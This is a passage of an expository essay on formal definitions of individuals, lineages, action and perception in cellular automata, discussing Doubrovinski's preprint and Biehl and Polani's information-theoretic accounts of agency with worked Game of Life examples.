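The theorem covers only the four fronts, which the proof specifies in advance. The preprint also proves that, at steps that are large powers of two, every later window that qualifies as a descendant lies at just one front, apart from a limited number of cells. At steps 12 and 20, which are not powers of two, computations for a square of side 4 found sixteen squares that determine the original, instead of four. It is still a conjecture that the full genealogy has four individuals at all times from step $q$.

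The split also doesn't show that the pattern reproduces itself, since the rule does the same to any pattern. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (Doubrovinski, 2026) treats self-reproduction as a separate question. Its definition requires a part that works as a code, whose changes the offspring inherit, and a part that works as a machine, which the offspring rebuild from the code. The definition excludes rules that copy everything.

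### Half of one copy and half of another

Size and information alone do not pick out the four fronts. In the diagram, the leftmost column at step 2 contains the left column of the original square, and the rightmost column contains the right one. These columns are easy to locate, and together they have four cells, as many as the original, and determine it completely. By these standards the pair is as good a descendant as any of the four copies, although its columns are halves of two individuals that can no longer affect each other.

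Doubrovinski calls such windows chimeras and excludes them by requiring descendants to be connected. Two cells are neighbours if one can affect the other in a single step. A window is connected if, however it is divided in two, some cell in one part neighbours a cell in the other. A long strip of cells could still join the two halves of a chimera, so Doubrovinski also requires a descendant to be almost as small as possible.

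Connectedness applies only to the windows of a lineage, and an individual can consist of several lineages, so an individual's parts can be scattered. Krakauer and colleagues discuss ant colonies as candidates, although the ants are not always in physical contact. A colony could qualify if disturbances of one ant were recoverable from others, though full transmission would be a demanding condition for a colony to meet.

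### The ship of Theseus

In an old puzzle that Doubrovinski uses as an illustration, carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, and someone builds a second ship from the old planks. Either ship has some claim to be the original. While the old planks are still in place, a disturbance to the ship reaches both later ships. After they are removed, a disturbance to an old plank reaches only the reassembled ship, and a disturbance to the hull reaches only the repaired one. One individual has become two, so the event is a fission. The genealogy records when the fission happened, but not which ship is the original.

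This answer depends on how the carpenters work. A scratch on an old plank travels with the plank to the reassembled ship, but it reaches the repaired ship only if the carpenters copy it onto the new plank. If they work from standard plans instead, the fully repaired ship carries no information about disturbances to the original planks, so it is not a descendant. The reassembled ship would then be the only descendant.

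The problem affects anything that repairs itself, because repair removes the traces of a disturbance. The two-by-two block in the Game of Life is a simple example. In an otherwise empty area, its four cells have sixteen possible states. Five of them, those with three or four live cells, become a block one step later, and the other eleven leave no live cells. The result therefore carries about 0.9 of the 4 bits on average. Ignoring the constants, the block passes the test only if $k$ is at least 3.5 bits, which is almost all of the 4 bits.

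A glider probably does not meet the definition either, because almost any other arrangement of its cells breaks up and never reaches the place where the glider would have been a few hundred steps later. The preprint does not discuss the Game of Life, so these results come from applying its definitions by hand. Testing only small disturbances would not help, because a block repairs those. Most of the patterns that people call individuals in the Game of Life restore their own form, and the definition suits them less well than it suits things that carry arbitrary contents, such as a message.

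### Fusion without a survivor

Doubrovinski describes fusion as the reverse of the ship's division. Two lineages come into contact, and a disturbance to either then reaches the other. If they separate again, the genealogy contains a loop. The number of independent loops measures how far the genealogy departs from a simple branching tree, as it does when bacteria exchange genes. As with fission, the genealogy does not determine which lineage survives.

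The three-bit collisions show how this differs from CLI. Bits A and B record what is present before the collision, and C records what is present afterwards. The preprint does not consider this model, and its unspecified constants would swamp single bits, but we can still check which disturbances reach C in each history:

| Law | History (A, B, C) | Changing A changes C | Changing B changes C | Result |
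|---|---|---|---|---|
| C copies A | 1, 1, 1 | yes | no | C continues A |
| C = A or B | 1, 1, 1 | no | no | C continues neither |
| C = A and B | 1, 1, 1 | yes | yes | fusion |
| C = A xor B | 1, 0, 1 | yes | yes | fusion |

These results do not depend on how common A and B are, which is an advantage over CLI, where the rarity of a partner affects how strongly the survivor belongs to it. But the "or" case is awkward because either A or B would have been enough to produce C. Removing just one makes no difference, so C has no ancestor, even though it would not exist if both were removed. Philosophers know this problem from cases in which two people each fire a fatal shot. CLI gives the more natural answer that both A and B continue in C.

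### No preferred individuals

We can use disturbances to track a region we have already chosen, but it is harder to use them to decide which regions are worth choosing. Lizier and Prokopenko found this in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) when they measured single cells in rule 54, a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which gliders cross a regular background. Information flow was about as high in the background as in the gliders, because the same rule operates in both. Transfer entropy, which measures how much a neighbour helps to predict a cell's next state once the cell's own past is known, was high in the gliders and almost zero in the background. They suggest that a version of information flow for larger structures might distinguish the gliders from the background.

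Doubrovinski considers all larger windows, which gives individuals nested within individuals. The preprint proposes a test of autonomy to find preferred sizes among them. A window passes if its disturbances arrive in full at some later window, while disturbances of the surrounding cells contribute at most $k$ bits there.

The parity rule has no preferred individuals by this test, because a disturbance has the same effect whatever the cells contain. Every window of a given shape therefore gets the same result in every history. For a square of side 4 with a margin two cells wide, the margin contributes nothing to the east front at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but the full 16 bits at steps 5, 6 and 10.

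A more selective result requires a rule that allows real boundaries. Doubrovinski explains why two simple ideas fail. If a membrane consists of cells in a special state, a random disturbance of the window almost certainly breaks it. If the rule makes certain cells permanently inert, the regions they enclose are separate from the start and can be found without a measure of information. A membrane that repairs itself after a disturbance might work, and would connect the approach with Beer's work on self-maintenance. The preprint lists constructing such a rule as an open problem.

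The preprint also compares its approach with Krakauer and colleagues' measures, Ay and Polani's information flow, integrated information theory and autopoiesis. It uses seven conditions, such as telling copies apart and representing fission and fusion. Its own approach meets all seven, which is unsurprising because its definitions were designed to meet them. Doubrovinski calls the entries for the other approaches provisional and leaves several as question marks. The comparison omits CLI, which would meet the condition that a criterion must not depend on the history alone, but not the condition that a criterion must work without a distribution over histories.

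## From entities to agents: action and perception

A criterion for individuals may pick out both a soap bubble and a bacterium, so an agent must be more than an individual. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) found a rough consensus that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms. Biehl adopts this description, adds perception because many other authors require it, and defines action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns. His definitions apply to any entity set, so they do not depend on CLI being the right criterion.

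### Acting when the law fixes everything

People usually distinguish an action from other events by saying that someone makes it happen. In a lawful system, however, the law and the starting state determine everything except what the law leaves to chance, so an entity cannot add anything. Treating entities as patterns over time makes the problem worse, because such a pattern already contains its whole lifetime and has no open choices at any step.

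Biehl avoids the problem by asking when people speak of actions. The Romans attributed lightning to the gods, but few people did so once physics could explain it. We still attribute actions to animals, whose brains are hidden and extremely complicated. Biehl suspects that if we could follow everything in a brain, the behaviour it produces would look to us like an apple falling. He therefore ties action to unpredictability, and looks for events that cannot be predicted from anything outside the entity.

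An entity $x$ acts at time $t$ in a given history if there is another entity $y$ such that:

1. $y$ occurs in a different possible history;
2. at time $t$, $x$ and $y$ occupy the same cells;
3. at time $t$, all other cells have the same values in both histories;
4. at time $t+1$, the time slices of $x$ and $y$ differ.

Both entities must have time slices at $t$ and $t+1$. Biehl calls $y$ a co-action entity. The definition needs no theory of observers, because any observer in the system would be among the "other cells", which are identical in the two histories. Biehl and Polani point out that even an observer who could once tell the two entities apart must have forgotten the difference by time $t$.

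An action is a value action if the next slices cover the same cells but have different values, and an extent action if they cover different cells. For example, a cell that never changes performs a value action at every step, because it is alive now and at the next step, but in another history with the same surroundings it is dead at both steps.

Gliders provide an example of an extent action. The calculation is not from the literature, and it uses Beer's 22-cell gliders as the entity set. It starts from the pair of gliders that cover the same cells with different values:

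```
glider 1            glider 2
t       t+1         t       t+1
.#.     ...         .#.     .##
..#     #.#         .##     #.#
###     .##         #.#     ..#
...     .#.         ...     ...
```

The first glider is heading towards the lower right and the second towards the upper right. If the rest of the grid is empty, the cells outside the 22 are the same whichever glider is present, yet one step later the two gliders cover different cells. Each therefore acts by moving in its own direction. Every configuration of the glider has such a counterpart, so a lone glider on a large enough grid acts at every step.

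Although nobody ever observes two histories, Biehl argues that an unrealised one matters because anyone who models the entity from outside lacks the information to tell which of two next steps will follow, and so has to allow for both.

### The perception-action loop

The perception-action loop is the standard model of an agent. It has two interacting variables, the agent's memory $M_t$ and its environment $E_t$, and the next state of each depends on the present state of both. The modeller chooses in advance what the agent is, and the agent exists in every history and always occupies the same variable. Biehl treats every possible sequence of memory states as an entity, which makes the loop a special case of his own model. All actions in the loop are value actions.

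The measure of autonomy that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008 includes non-heteronomy, which means that the environment does not determine the agent. They measure it by the conditional entropy $H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)$, the average uncertainty, in bits, about the agent's next state given the environment's current state. Biehl and Polani show that this entropy is above zero exactly when some entity acts at time $t$. A positive value means that the environment sometimes leaves at least two next states possible, each an alternative to the other. With $n$ possible next states, the entropy is at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

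However, the entropy does not distinguish an agent that determines its own next state from one that tosses a coin. A standard identity separates the two:

$$H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t) = I(M_{t+1};M_t\mid E_t) + H(M_{t+1}\mid M_t,E_t)$$

The first term on the right is the autonomy $A$ of Krakauer and colleagues, the information that the agent's own state adds once we know the environment. The second is pure chance. The following values, in bits, are for an agent and an environment of one bit each. Each bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are independent except in the last row:

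| Next state of the agent | Non-heteronomy | Own contribution | Chance | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its present state | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Copied from the environment | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| A fair coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Same as its present state, which the environment always matches | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The definition correctly implies that the copying agent doesn't act, since its environment fully determines what it does. The results in the last two rows are less satisfactory. The coin-tossing agent counts as acting even though nothing about it influences what happens next. The agent in the last row follows the same rule as the one in the first, but it doesn't count as acting because its environment contains a perfect record of its state. By the same reasoning, a person would no longer count as acting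 once a scanner held a complete and reliable copy of their relevant brain state.

Biehl is aware of the problem with chance. Bertschinger and colleagues address it in the other part of their measure, which requires the agent to determine its own next state to some degree. Biehl instead relies on the entity set to address it, because he expects a good criterion for entities to exclude random events that are unconnected with the rest of a pattern.

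### Perception as influence

For perception, Biehl starts from a construction already common for the perception-action loop. Suppose the environment has three possible states, and the agent moves from its present state to a particular next state with probability 0.9, 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the environment's state. The first two environment states affect the agent in the same way, so it cannot distinguish them and has only two possible perceptions. If all three probabilities were equal, it would perceive nothing. In the table, only the second and third agents perceive anything, and of these only the third also acts.

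This notion of perception covers every effect of the environment on the agent. For example, a stone that warms up in the sun perceives the sunlight if its temperature is part of its state.

An entity that is a fixed pattern has only one next slice, so there are no other outcomes for the environment to influence. As with action, Biehl finds the alternatives in other entities:

1. Take all entities that are identical to $x$ up to time $t$ and also have a slice at $t+1$. These are the co-perception entities.
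2. Keep only the environments at time $t$ that can occur together with at least one of them.
3. Group the entities by their next slice. Each group is a branch.
4. For each environment, calculate the probability of each branch.
5. Put environments that give the same probabilities into one class. Each class is a perception.

The third step is necessary because two entities may look alike for a long time and differ only at, say, step 50. That difference should not count as something perceived at step 1. For the fourth step, let $e$ be an environment, $h$ the shared past, $b$ a branch and $y_{>t}$ the future of an entity $y$. The probability of the branch is

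$$p(b\mid e,h) = \frac{\sum_{y\in b} p(y_{>t}\mid e,h)}{\sum_{\text{all } y} p(y_{>t}\mid e,h)}$$

The denominator is needed because the history may continue without any of these entities. In the perception-action loop the agent always continues, so the denominator is 1, and the definition reduces to the usual one.

Because of the denominator, an entity perceives only those differences between environments that affect its next slice if it survives. Biehl does not discuss this odd consequence. Suppose one environment is harmless, another destroys the entity 99 times out of 100, and all survivors have the same next slice in both. After division, the branch has probability 1 in each case, so the entity cannot perceive the difference. The definition does not classify an environment that always destroys the entity. For a living thing, however, the difference between safe and deadly surroundings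 is perhaps the most important one.

### What a glider can distinguish

Beer had already grouped a glider's possible surroundings by their effect on it, and called the result its cognitive domain. In the Game of Life, the whole grid determines the next step, so each environment leads to one branch with probability 1. A glider's perceptions are then the groups of surroundings that turn it into the same next configuration. It cannot distinguish an empty grid from one with another glider ten cells away, because both lead to the same configuration at the next step. Most arrangements of the cells around a glider destroy it, and these fall outside its perceptions.

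Biehl is confident that his definition generalises Beer's groups to stochastic systems, but he does not prove it. The two accounts differ on action. For Biehl and Polani, an action requires both that the entity continues and that an alternative could have occurred in the same surroundings.

### Why entities must not share a past

The branch probabilities make sense only if at most one of the co-perception entities can occur in any given history. Otherwise, the sums count some histories twice. Biehl therefore needs the weaker form of non-interpenetration, which prevents two different entities with the same past from occurring in the same history.

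The ι-entities violate this condition even in the simplest case, the cell that keeps its value. The ι-entity covering the cell's first two steps and the one covering all three start out identical and occur in the same history. Gliders would also violate the condition if the entity set contained both a glider's first ten steps and its first twenty.

Without the condition, we can still define perception by selecting some co-perception entities that exclude one another, but the result depends on the selection. Biehl calculated an example in his noisy two-cell system. He compared three ι-entities, all of which start with the bottom cell at 1. The environment is the top cell at that time:

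| ι-entity | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | bottom 1 | top 0 | top 0, bottom 1 |
| $y$ | bottom 1 | top 1 | top 1, bottom 1 |
| $z$ | bottom 1 | top 1, bottom 1 | top 1, bottom 1 |

Here $x$ excludes both $y$ and $z$, but $y$ and $z$ can occur together. If we compare $x$ with $y$, the probability of $x$ is 98.97 per cent when the top cell starts at 0 and 1.03 per cent when it starts at 1. If we compare $x$ with $z$, the figures are 98.98 and 1.03 per cent. Both comparisons give the same two perceptions, so the choice between them doesn't matter here, but in a larger system it could change which environments fall into the same class.

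The example is also a strange case of perception. The entity covers the bottom cell at the first step and the top cell at the second. Its next value depends on the top cell's earlier value mainly because the entity has moved onto that cell, which usually still holds the old value. This is more like absorbing part of the environment than perceiving it. The parts of $x$ are also only weakly integrated. Dividing it into its top and bottom cells gives an SLI of about 0.014 bits, so its CLI can be no higher than that.

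As one remedy, Biehl considers his rule of keeping only the partition with the lowest SLI in each history. He would then also have to change his definitions of action and perception, because they assume one entity set for all histories, whereas the rule gives each history its own.

### An action that its author questioned

In the two-cell system without noise, Biehl found value actions but neither extent actions nor perceptions. Each cell's present value completely determines its future, so nothing else can influence that future. The noisy system has both kinds of action as well as perceptions, and one ι-entity can act and perceive at the same step.

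One of the extent actions troubled him. At the first step, the two entities occupy the same cell with the same value, and their environments are also the same. At the second step, one entity occupies the bottom cell and the other the top cell. This difference comes only from the noise, and the entity set was supposed to exclude such cases.

Biehl considers four explanations and finds problems with all of them:

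- The definition of action is too weak, and an entity's present slice should have to determine its next one to some degree. But if actions already connect the slices, he asks, why do we need a separate notion of entity?
- The ι-entity criterion is too weak. He would find this surprising, since it tests every partition.
- Nothing is wrong, and the parts are connected in some way that becomes apparent only over the whole history.
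- Such events are actions, or precursors of actions, but an entity that performs them cannot be an agent because they serve no goal.

The example of the switch that leaves a random value in cell 1 or moves it to cell 2 suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Suppose a coin toss outside the grid replaces the switch. The patterns "cell 1 was 1 and is still 1" and "cell 1 was 1 and cell 2 is now 1" are both clearly ι-entities. They are the same at the first step and occupy different cells at the second. Each is therefore an extent action, although only the toss decided between them. CLI requires the slices to be related, but it doesn't require the earlier slice to determine which cells the later one covers.

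The first explanation is the most promising, and Biehl's objection to it does not seem decisive. A connection from one step to the next would not establish which slices belong to the same thing over a whole lifetime, so we would still need a notion of entity. The formula above separates an agent's own contribution from chance for value actions, but Biehl and Polani note that nobody has yet derived comparable formulas for extent actions.

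The definition also has a gap unrelated to noise. It requires the alternative entity to occur in a different history but does not rule out that it also occurs in the same one. If entities overlap, two patterns that coincide now and cover different cells at the next step may both occur in the same history, and each then counts as something the other could have done instead. Biehl points this out and leaves open whether to exclude such cases.

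A difference between possible histories is therefore not enough for an entity to count as acting in any ordinary sense. It shows that the surroundings did not determine what happened, but the entity may have had no part in determining it either.

### The missing goals

Many philosophers would say that an action must also have a purpose. Biehl allows actions without a purpose but requires an agent's actions to be directed at a goal. He does not define goal-directedness, which Biehl and Polani also leave to future work. Biehl expects a definition to connect perceptions with actions, so that what an entity does over time is adapted to what it perceives.

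Such a definition would exclude the unchanging cell, which acts at every step but perceives nothing it could respond to. It would also have to exclude the third agent in the table, which acts and perceives but follows a rule with no obvious goal. It could not simply rule out randomness, which Biehl and Polani acknowledge can be useful. An animal that turns at random, for example, may be harder for a predator to catch.

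Some authors also require the goal to be the agent's own, such as its continued existence. This requirement would suit Beer's approach, in which an entity already maintains itself. But the glider also maintains itself, and hardly anyone thinks it has the goal of doing so.

Biehl also describes two ways to test a complete definition. Given a model of a beaker of chemicals, the definition should predict the conditions under which something like a bacterium appears. More practically, it could predict which simulated systems contain agents, and researchers could then run the simulations and judge whether the results are convincing. He expects neither test to be possible soon.
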